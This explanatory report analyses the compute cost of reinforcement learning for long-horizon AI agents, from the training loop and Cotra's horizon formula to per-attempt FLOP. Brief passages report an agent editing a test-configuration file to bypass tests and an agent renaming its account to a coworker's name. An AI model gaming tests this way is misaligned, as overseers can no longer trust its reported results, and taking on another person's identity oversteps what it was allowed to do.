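# Rollout length and the compute cost of training long-horizon AI agents

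## How agents learn from attempts, and why longer tasks might cost more

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, often for many steps without a person approving each one. Developers train agents in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the same network attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the network so that behaviour that led to good scores becomes more common. Both stages use computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The amount of computation RL needs depends partly on how long the attempts run, and agents now take on work that would take a skilled person hours or days. Whether training for such work has to stay expensive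 matters to the companies that pay for it, and also to lawmakers, because some proposals for controlling AI rely on limiting training compute.

### The training loop

Suppose a user of a Python date library reports that its parser crashes on 29 February. To turn the report into a training task, a developer needs its text, the unrepaired code, an isolated computer (a sandbox) where a model can run commands, and tests that fail now and should pass once the bug is fixed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, use "environment" to mean the actions a model can take and the surroundings they affect, and "task" to mean an instruction together with its grader.

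Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on 7,249 tasks of this kind. The model reads the report and writes a command, such as a search for "February". The sandbox runs it and returns the output. The model then reads everything so far and writes another command, which might open a file, change some lines or run a script. A submit command ends the attempt, and the tests run. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The researchers also subtract a penalty when an attempt runs past a set number of steps. A single score like this is called an outcome reward. One complete attempt, from first action to reward, is called a rollout or an episode.

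One score means little until there is something to compare it with, so the model attempts each task ten times. Ten is the group size. Say three of the ten attempts at the date bug succeed. The average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

A success gets an advantage of +1.53 and a failure gets −0.65. The training software then adjusts the network's weights to make each token the model wrote more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size. This is called a policy gradient update. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains both a clever search and a pointless detour, the update reinforces both. The problem of working out which actions deserve credit is called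 credit assignment.

If all ten attempts fail, or all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model can solve, but not reliably. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

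Golubev and colleagues used this method to raise the share of issues a model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, from 11% to 39%. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts took it to 20%, and reinforcement learning took it the rest of the way. Companies now run the same loop at large scale. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 coding-agent training runs at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks of October 2026. Amazon's trainers grade each patch in a separate sandbox and remove changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests.

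### Three quantities that share the name "horizon"

Researchers use "long-horizon" loosely to describe demanding agent tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the literature conflates the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to, and the persistence of a system's memory. Calculating training cost requires distinguishing three other quantities: the time a person would need for the task, the length of the model's attempt, and the delay between an action and informative feedback.

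The best-known measure of task length is based on human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. If an engineer new to the date library needs forty minutes to repair the 29 February bug, it is a forty-minute task, however long a model spends on it. The work also has to form one connected task, so METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

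Rollout length is the size of an attempt, in tokens or steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one coding set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) logged an average of 27.2 million total tokens per attempt on 20 very long software tasks. Such totals can count the same text many times, because an agent rereads its history at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of running coding agents comes far more from the text they read than from the text they write. Length also depends on how well the attempt goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty.

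The delay before feedback varies even within one attempt. If the model misspells a function name in the date library, an error message arrives one step later, but if its repair to the parser breaks dates before 1900, nothing may look wrong until the final tests. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between error and visible symptom was 67% of the run. An outcome reward adds further delay because the score comes only after the last step. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This delay is related to Ajeya Cotra's "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt.

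A task that takes a person a long time can be quick for an agent, and vice versa. Imagine that the date library needs support for a second calendar. A person who has never seen the code might spend a working day on it, mostly reading documentation and correcting false starts. An agent that knows the calendar's rules from pretraining could write the conversion in one go and finish in twenty minutes, with test results every few seconds. These numbers are invented, but METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. In the other direction, Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker where some code was stored, copy it and start a server, which would probably take a person a few minutes. The agent renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent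 the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The attempt took 98 actions and 22 minutes.

Bai and colleagues compared experts' time estimates for 500 coding tasks with the number of tokens agents used on them. The rank correlation was only 0.32, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under fifteen minutes. A time horizon in human hours therefore cannot be converted directly into an estimate of compute.

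### What the training costs

The compute for reinforcement learning is a product of four numbers:

**RL compute = number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × FLOP per token**

The number of tasks includes repeats, so a task used three times counts as three. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues) defines the sampling budget as attempts per problem × problems per batch × iterations, which covers the first two factors. Task length enters the calculation through the other two, which convert attempts into FLOP.

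*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives real values for short tasks. Each batch held 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem. An attempt could fill up to 16,384 tokens, including the problem, so a batch held at most 12.6 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes two FLOP per model parameter and learning from it takes six more. For the paper's 8-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 8 × 10¹⁷ for a full batch. The rule leaves out the extra computation needed to attend to a long history.

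Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates the compute cost of a task in dollars. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five uses. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in persuading buyers that compute is too valuable to spend on cheap ones, and a token price is only a rough proxy for FLOP. Still, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of building a task at $200 to $2,000, so compute would be the larger expense.

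The formula omits the cost of the sandboxes, but this error is small for coding tasks. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandbox resources cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors (GPUs) in three of their four groups of runs.

### The argument that long tasks stay expensive

The Interconnects newsletter essay *What comes next with reinforcement learning* compares training that generates 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer with the tasks people hoped to train on next, which would take 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer and might return feedback only after hours or days. Going from 100,000 tokens to 10 million takes a hundred times as much compute if the other three factors stay the same. The argument that nothing will offset that increase has four premises.

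1. Longer tasks need longer attempts.
2. An attempt gives about the same amount of feedback whatever its length.
3. The number of attempts needed does not fall as tasks lengthen.
4. Better training environments do not change any of this.

If all four are true, each unit of feedback takes more compute as tasks get longer. Training agents for long tasks would then continue to need a lot of compute, and a limit on compute would limit how far developers can take that training.

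Longer tasks need longer attempts on average. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems, 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and 100,000 to more than 500,000 for agent tasks. But the correlation in Bai and colleagues' data is weak, so it isn't safe to assume that attempt length is strictly proportional to task length, particularly where "longer" means the task takes a person longer.

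When training rewards only the outcome, a longer attempt yields less feedback per token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, reports that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. A right-or-wrong grade gives one verdict on either answer, so the longer answer gets about half as much feedback per token. Chen and colleagues report that, across agent research, outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by building denser, step-by-step signals. The claim about feedback per token is therefore much safer for pass-or-fail scoring than for scoring in general.

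The number of attempts may rise with task length, because long tasks tend to be harder. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, all the attempts in a group of ten will fail about 82% of the time, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. But this assumes the model starts on long tasks without preparation, and developers can choose when in training to introduce them.

The premise about environments conflicts with much industry opinion. Barber and Denain report that building good tasks in quantity has become a key bottleneck. Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader without doing the work. A grader that is harder to fool makes the verdict on the date library more trustworthy, but the attempt still takes as many tokens and ends in one verdict. An environment that also scored progress along the way would give more feedback per attempt, though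 whether that is a "better environment" or a different training method is partly a question of definition.

How much compute a hundredfold increase would add depends on how much reinforcement learning already uses. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Making its attempts a hundred times longer, with everything else unchanged, would have raised that to nearly four times the pretraining compute. Developers have since sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's growing more than tenfold from o1 to o3, so a hundredfold increase would now multiply a much larger amount.

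There are three main replies. A model can start on short tasks and move up to longer ones (a curriculum). Developers can split a long task into parts and train on or score the parts separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones that the model never trained on.

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the FLOP that a developer may use to train an AI model. Some people who want to keep AI to tools (systems that do bounded jobs under human direction) rely on such a cap. They expect it to allow training on short tasks but prevent developers from training agents that can work independently for days. This works only if the compute needed for training rises enough with task length to exceed the cap, and stays above it as training methods improve.

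## The horizon term in the biological anchors model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) contains an earlier version of the argument that long tasks will continue to require a lot of compute, and gives a formula for it. Cotra tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to how large such a model might be, then estimated how much training data a model of that size would need. The total compute depended heavily on how long the model would have to act before anyone could tell whether it was doing well. She called this length of time her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

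### The formula

Her estimate of training compute is a product:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second, in FLOP per subjective second. Her central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
- P is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
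- K and α are constants that describe how data needs grow with model size. K × P^α is the number of data points. Her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points.

A subjective second is the amount of model activity that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report uses reading as an example. People read three or four words per second, so every three or four words a language model processes count as one subjective second, however fast its hardware runs.

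F × H is the compute needed for one data point, and K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. The formula for reinforcement learning compute has the same structure, with attempts in place of data points. The number of data points depends on the size of the model, P, and not on the horizon, H, so doubling the horizon doubles the total compute. This builds in the assumption that longer tasks do not need fewer attempts. Hilton and colleagues later tested the relationship between task length and the number of attempts by experiment.

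AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the first part of Cotra's report, which defines effective horizon length as "how much data the model must process" before it becomes reasonably clear "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". When a model predicts text, the next word shows almost immediately whether a small change to its weights helped, but when it repairs bugs in the date library, there may be no evidence until the final tests. Each piece of evidence takes more computation when the wait is longer.

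In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she framed the same question as "what counts as a data point". For a language model, a data point could be one word. For a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it could be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss, and for a mathematics problem, an hour's work followed by checking the answer. Her most extreme case was an animal's whole life, which shows only whether the animal reproduced.

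### Three ranges

Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000. Within a range, she treated every tenfold step as equally likely. The last column shows how much weight she gave each range in her overall forecast, as Epoch AI reports it.

| Range | Effective horizon (subjective time) | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
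| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 20% |

For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The remaining 35% of the weight went to the chance that every estimate was too low and to estimates based on other biological quantities. These quantities included the computation a human brain does while growing up (about 10²⁸ FLOP after her adjustments) and the computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons (about 10⁴¹ FLOP).

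These medians are rough. The median horizon rises by a factor of 1,000 from row to row, so the compute should too, but it rises by a factor of about 3,000. Epoch AI's guide gives 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP, each about 300 times the last. Putting Cotra's central values into the formula gives results two to twenty times higher than her medians. Her text also lists 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, which doesn't fit a median of one year; Epoch AI has 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. None of this changes the size of the effect much. In the formula, going from a horizon of half a minute to one of a year multiplies the compute by about a million.

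### Why long horizons might be needed

Cotra thought some useful work didn't need long horizons. She guessed that short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient, in areas such as customer service calls and routine programming. For programming, she imagined reinforcement learning that rewards code for compiling and passing its tests, which is close to how developers train coding agents now. Her case for long horizons rested mainly on the ability to learn a new skill as efficiently as a person does.

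Neural networks learn slowly by human standards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players generally practise for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar jobs while doing them, or learn a new research field with little human help, and so would have to learn far more efficiently than this. She doubted that researchers could write such an algorithm by hand, because the standard learning algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, had been in use for decades without improving dramatically. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, in which ordinary slow training searches for a model that has its own, faster way of learning.

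Meta-learning makes the horizon long because comparing two learners requires letting both of them learn something. If the skill takes months to learn, each comparison takes months of subjective time. Humans' ability to learn probably came from natural selection, which worked over generations that lasted months or years, so Cotra used the length of a generation as a naive default for H. She added that the true figure could be much lower.

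The analogy is weaker than the rest of the argument. Evolution produced good learners from very sparse feedback, but that is no reason to think feedback has to be so sparse. Natural selection could act only on survival and reproduction, while a developer can test what a model has learned after a minute, an hour or a day.

By 2022 she had moved towards shorter horizons herself, because she had changed her view of what transformative AI would need to do. She now believed that automating most AI research would be enough, and that coding models trained over short horizons might manage that without learning new skills efficiently. She had not seen much evidence that meta-learning needed less compute than she had thought.

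### A worked example: learning a new video game

One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need several hours of play to get good at a game, and she assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. She chose a model size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second.

One data point then takes 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which comes to $200 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The formula printed in her report has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be. That would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a price of $4 billion, so her answer must come from the 3 × 10⁹ in her text.

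The model would play 65 billion one-hour sessions, or more than seven million years of video games. If one second of play were enough to judge a change to the model, the same training would cost about $65,000.

Cotra thought the price explained why nobody had demonstrated such a model, since learning video games quickly isn't worth $200 million. She also used the arithmetic to argue against a more optimistic idea, that there is only a little to learn over long horizons, perhaps no more than a genome can hold. A genome holds about 750 million bytes, so with one data point per byte, training would have cost less than $3 million. She took the failure of various attempts at meta-learning as substantial evidence that training was harder than that. Both inferences are fairly loose, because researchers in 2020 could just as easily have lacked the right method as the money.

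### Mixing short and long horizons

Few tasks have a single horizon. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and one strategy for the whole game. A language model has to learn grammar, which applies within a sentence, but it also has to learn that a character in a novel keeps the same name throughout. If the compute needed for a data point is proportional to its length, the effective horizon of the whole problem is an average weighted by the number of data points of each length. Cotra had heard three views on how long this average would be.

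Some people expected most training to be short-horizon, because they thought predicting what comes next would teach a model most of the concepts it needs, and a little fine-tuning would be enough to apply them to longer work. H would then stay near the bottom of the range. OpenAI's system for the team battle game Dota is a partial example. Cotra puts a typical game at about 20 minutes, but the system beat human players after training with a horizon of about 2 minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

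Others expected long-horizon training to use most of the compute, because they thought a fixed share of the data had to be long. If 1% of data points must last a year and the rest last a second, the average is about 1% of a year, or 3.7 days, and nearly all the compute goes to the long 1%. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began her research but was undecided by the end.

The third view is a compromise in which the number of data points falls off as they get longer. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share q of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Take ten levels, from 1 second to 10⁹ seconds, each ten times as long as the one before, and let the last level take whatever is left over. Then:

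**H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹**

Cotra gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows below come from the same formula.

| q | Effective horizon | Share of data points at the longest level | Share of compute at the longest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 0.2% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million | 56% |
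| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in 1 billion | 11% |

Each level has data points ten times as long as the level below, but only (1 − q) times as many, so the compute used per level changes by a factor of 10 × (1 − q) with each step up. At q = 0.9 that factor is exactly 1, and the levels use about the same amount of compute. Below 0.9, levels with longer data points use more compute. At q = 0.8, data points lasting 32 years are only one in two million, but they account for more than half of the compute.

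The dispute about curricula is over the value of q. A developer who expects a model that has mastered one-minute tasks to need only a few ten-minute tasks is assuming a high q. A sceptic might think that long tasks require skills that short ones can't teach, which implies a low q. With the rest of the formula held fixed, moving q from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the compute required by a factor of 150,000. Cotra offered the decay model as a simple picture of how curriculum learning might work, and she had no measurement of q to put into it.

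The mix of data that companies have used doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent that works alone for a week may need a different mix. AI Futures Project guessed that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Those shares happen to match q = 0.9, but they reflect what developers found cheap and easy to grade.

The value of q matters less if the agent needs to work for a day rather than for decades. If the levels stop at 10⁵ seconds, about 28 hours, the effective horizon is 9.4 hours at q = 0.2 and 57 seconds at q = 0.8. The ratio between the two horizons falls from 150,000 to about 600, which is still large enough to determine whether a developer can afford the training.

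Cotra listed several ways to reduce H: using human feedback or demonstrations instead of distant results, building long reasoning out of short steps, relying on short-horizon behaviour to generalise, finding long-horizon skills simple enough to learn from few examples, choosing work with quick feedback, and stopping the agent early while the consequences of its actions play out. She expected these methods to require a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020 to cut horizons to a few minutes.

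### Can anyone measure a horizon?

Readers had trouble with the term from the start. One asked what its unit was, since an amount of data has units of information but H is in subjective seconds. For the formula to work, H has to be in subjective seconds per data point. The conversion is possible with the extra assumption that a model takes in data at a steady rate per subjective second.

The definition also combines delay with noise. In the written report, the horizon grows with anything that makes it harder to tell whether a change helped, including random outcomes and rare but important inputs. In the interview with Filan, Cotra separated the two. An image classifier that finds out whether it was right only when a coin lands heads needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Making a pot of coffee involves less noise but a longer horizon, because several steps have to happen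 in order before there is anything to judge. Running more attempts in parallel averages out noise, but the delay can be shortened only by giving rewards partway through the task.

Filan asked why this mattered for an estimate of total computation. She said she was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but that horizons were clearly getting longer. In 2015, researchers trained systems on Atari games with settings that gave weight only to about the next seven seconds. By 2020, the equivalent period for StarCraft and Dota was several minutes.

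Another early reader doubted that data needs would grow in direct proportion to the horizon. Cotra agreed that the form of the relationship was very uncertain, but she predicted that it would be linear in clean, artificial cases. For example, she expected that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would double the compute needed for training.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* (Villalobos, 2023), written for Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence and tentatively concluded that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, partly because horizons are so hard to measure. Theory gives the hypothesis some support, because longer tasks in reinforcement learning make the estimated direction of improvement noisier, and it takes proportionally more samples to compensate. But published measurements of the exponent α varied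 widely between domains, and Villalobos thought many of them were wrong even though world-class teams had made them. The most careful measurement for language, known as Chinchilla, found an exponent of 1, compared with 0.8 in Cotra's example.

Forecasters could instead estimate a horizon by reasoning about how quickly the task gives feedback. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second and running a company gives it over months or years, which suggests horizons up to eight orders of magnitude apart. Villalobos warned that this approach probably overestimates the compute needed for training, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner. Nobody knows how to divide such a task into shorter feedback loops or how much each loop matters.

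His other reason was that curricula and transfer from related tasks save compute. A developer can train mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of long-task training at the end, in which case using the long task's horizon in the formula will overestimate the total compute. Villalobos suggested dividing training into phases and applying the formula to each with its own horizon, though he had not tested this. He leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones, with language-model pretraining as a leading example.

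This objection is to inferring H from the task, and it leaves open whether long data points take a lot of compute. In the phase of training that uses day-long attempts, each attempt may take all the compute the formula implies. But the formula doesn't give the size of that phase, which is the same unknown as q.

### How the model looks in 2026

Cotra's median date for transformative AI, about 2050, now looks too late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander attributed most of the error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The figure was about 200% in later data. With smaller errors included, effective compute (computation adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky was much harsher,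 arguing in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and its allies had reached their views on timelines by invalid reasoning and had let those views control funding.

None of this tests the horizon term directly. When effective compute grows quickly, a large error in H moves the forecast by only a few years. A thousandfold increase in H would push the forecast date back by 5.4 years at the growth rate Cotra's model assumed and by 2.9 years at the actual rate. Under a compute cap, more spending and cheaper chips could no longer make up for a higher H. If algorithms alone improve threefold a year, the same increase would cause a delay of more than six years, so the value of H matters more to a regulator than it did to a forecaster.

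In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rules out the short range because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and were close to doing day-long tasks at the time of the review, without being generally intelligent. He thinks the long range is unlikely because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. That leaves hours to days, close to the middle of Cotra's estimates. This reasoning assumes that the length of task a model can complete is the horizon over which it had to learn. If q is high, a model can learn to do day-long tasks from training that consists almost entirely of short ones, so its success would be consistent with a short effective horizon.

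Cotra's H describes a learning problem, while METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, but the two ideas share some history as well as a name. AI Futures Project calls Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons it knows of, but traces its own use of the term more closely to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *BRIDGE* (2026) also credits Ngo, writing in 2023, with the idea of measuring AI by how long tasks take people, and describes METR's time horizon as a practical version of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced that version and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

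Forecasters have largely moved from comparisons with the brain to extrapolations of METR's results. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project credits brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record, but it considers METR's results better evidence and extrapolates them to estimate the effective compute needed for advanced AI.

METR's results also bear indirectly on the decay model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The analysis covers finished models, not the data needed to train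 them, but the decay model uses the same q for every tenfold step. If some steps are much harder than others, q probably varies too, and a value measured on tasks of a few minutes could be too optimistic for tasks of several hours.

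## What one long attempt costs in computation and time

A developer can calculate how much computation one attempt by a language-model agent takes from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. Cotra had to guess the computation per data point from the size of the brain and a horizon that nobody could measure. The time an attempt takes doesn't depend only on the model's computation, because a test suite can run for half an hour while the model computes nothing.

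### Eight FLOP per parameter per token

As a rule of thumb, a model uses two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six more to learn from it. Generating the token takes one forward pass through the network, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Learning from it takes another forward pass, then a backward pass that calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For a model with N parameters, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the total as 8N FLOP per token.

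N counts only active parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters and an attempt of one million tokens, the cost is:

**8 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP**

A group of 64 attempts at the same task takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly as much as 6,000 such groups.

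Some training methods need more computation than 8N. Many developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the new one for drifting too far from it. Running every attempt through the copy adds 2N, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10N with a copy and 8N without. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 12N when the trainer also recomputes, in a separate pass, how likely the model was to write each token. These additions increase the computation for short and long attempts by the same proportion.

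The million tokens include everything the model reads. File contents and test output pass through the network during the attempt and again during the update, even though the update reinforces only the tokens the model wrote. In *ThunderSync* (2026), an attempt at a coding task could fill 131,072 tokens of context, but the model could write only 16,384 of them. Agents that work from screenshots read even more. Epoch AI estimates that two images a second at 250 tokens each would use a million tokens in about half an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 14.4 million tokens, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on the example model.

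### Rereading the history

The rule assumes that the model processes each token once during the attempt. But an agent needs its whole history at every turn. Suppose the million-token attempt has 100 turns, each adding 10,000 tokens. If the model reprocessed the whole history each turn, it would process 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 20,000 on the second and a million on the last, for a total of 50.5 million. The attempt would take about 13 times as much computation.

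Developers avoid this by caching the intermediate results that later tokens will need, so on the next turn the model processes only the new text. Caches take up a lot of memory, though. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that keeps 890 bytes per token in GPU memory, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, so a single million-token attempt would fill almost five 80-gigabyte GPUs. When memory runs short, the system evicts some attempts' caches and has to recompute them later, which *WAR* (2026) describes as a bottleneck in training agents.

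By the 8N rule, generation should take a quarter of the FLOP, but it took 89% in the agent training that *Divergent Paths* (2026) analysed. That implies the model processed about 24 tokens during attempts for every token it learned from. Part of the gap arose because the trainer dropped groups in which every attempt got the same score. Rereading probably explains much of the rest. If the count includes text that a cache could have supplied, the true share is lower.

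### When attention starts to matter

The 8N rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones. For a token with L tokens before it, attention takes about 4 × L × d FLOP per layer, where d is the layer's width (how many numbers represent each token). In the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline model in *DiffuMamba* (2025), attention took 8% of a layer's FLOP at 1,024 tokens and about 83% of the total at 65,000 tokens.

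Attention catches up later in larger models, because they have more parameters for each unit of width. Say the example model has 80 layers with a width of 10,000. Attention then adds a tenth to the cost of a token after about 6,000 tokens and doubles it after 62,500. For a whole attempt of T tokens, including the update:

**attempt FLOP ≈ 8 × N × T + 8 × layers × d × T²**

The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent replaces its history with a short summary every 100,000 tokens. It leaves out the computation used for the summaries.

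| Tokens in the attempt | 8N rule alone | With full attention | Full attention, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 million | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 million | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

With full attention, lengthening an attempt from 100,000 tokens to 10 million multiplies the computation by 4,500, compared with 100 in the basic argument. Using summaries brings the factor back to 100.

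In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026) call this use of summaries compaction. They propose training the model to write good summaries with the same reinforcement learning that teaches it the task. A summary can leave out information the agent needs later. *ECHO* (2026) reports that summarising allows longer attempts but also leads agents to take more turns and write longer responses, which offsets some of the saving.

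Developers have also reduced the computation that attention requires. *GLM-5* (2026) describes full attention at 128,000 tokens as computationally prohibitive and has the model select which earlier tokens to attend to, which cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) limits each token to attending to 2,048 earlier ones. At a million tokens, this reduces attention FLOP 28-fold, although the gain in speed is smaller because selecting the tokens also takes time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes furthest, using only a quarter more computation to write a token with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. DeepSeek counts each low-precision operation as a half or a quarter of an operation, so the increase might be different under a cap that counted all operations equally.

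Attention therefore becomes a noticeable share of the computation after several thousand tokens in a large model with full attention, but remains a small share up to a million tokens in the most efficient designs. In these designs, the computation for an attempt is again roughly proportional to its length. It can't grow more slowly than that, because every token still has to pass through the active parameters. Developers can reduce the number of active parameters (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion when writing and 8 billion when reading), but this reduces the computation for short attempts too.

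### How long attempts are, and what they cost in dollars

Developers of open models mostly train on attempts much shorter than a million tokens. *VSearcher* (2026) trained a search agent on attempts of up to 30,000 tokens and 30 tool calls. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes a web-research agent with a context of 128,000 tokens and up to 150 tool calls, compared with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for earlier open agents of this kind. These are maximum lengths, so the average attempt is shorter. An attempt of 131,072 tokens, ThunderSync's limit, would take the example model about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with full attention.

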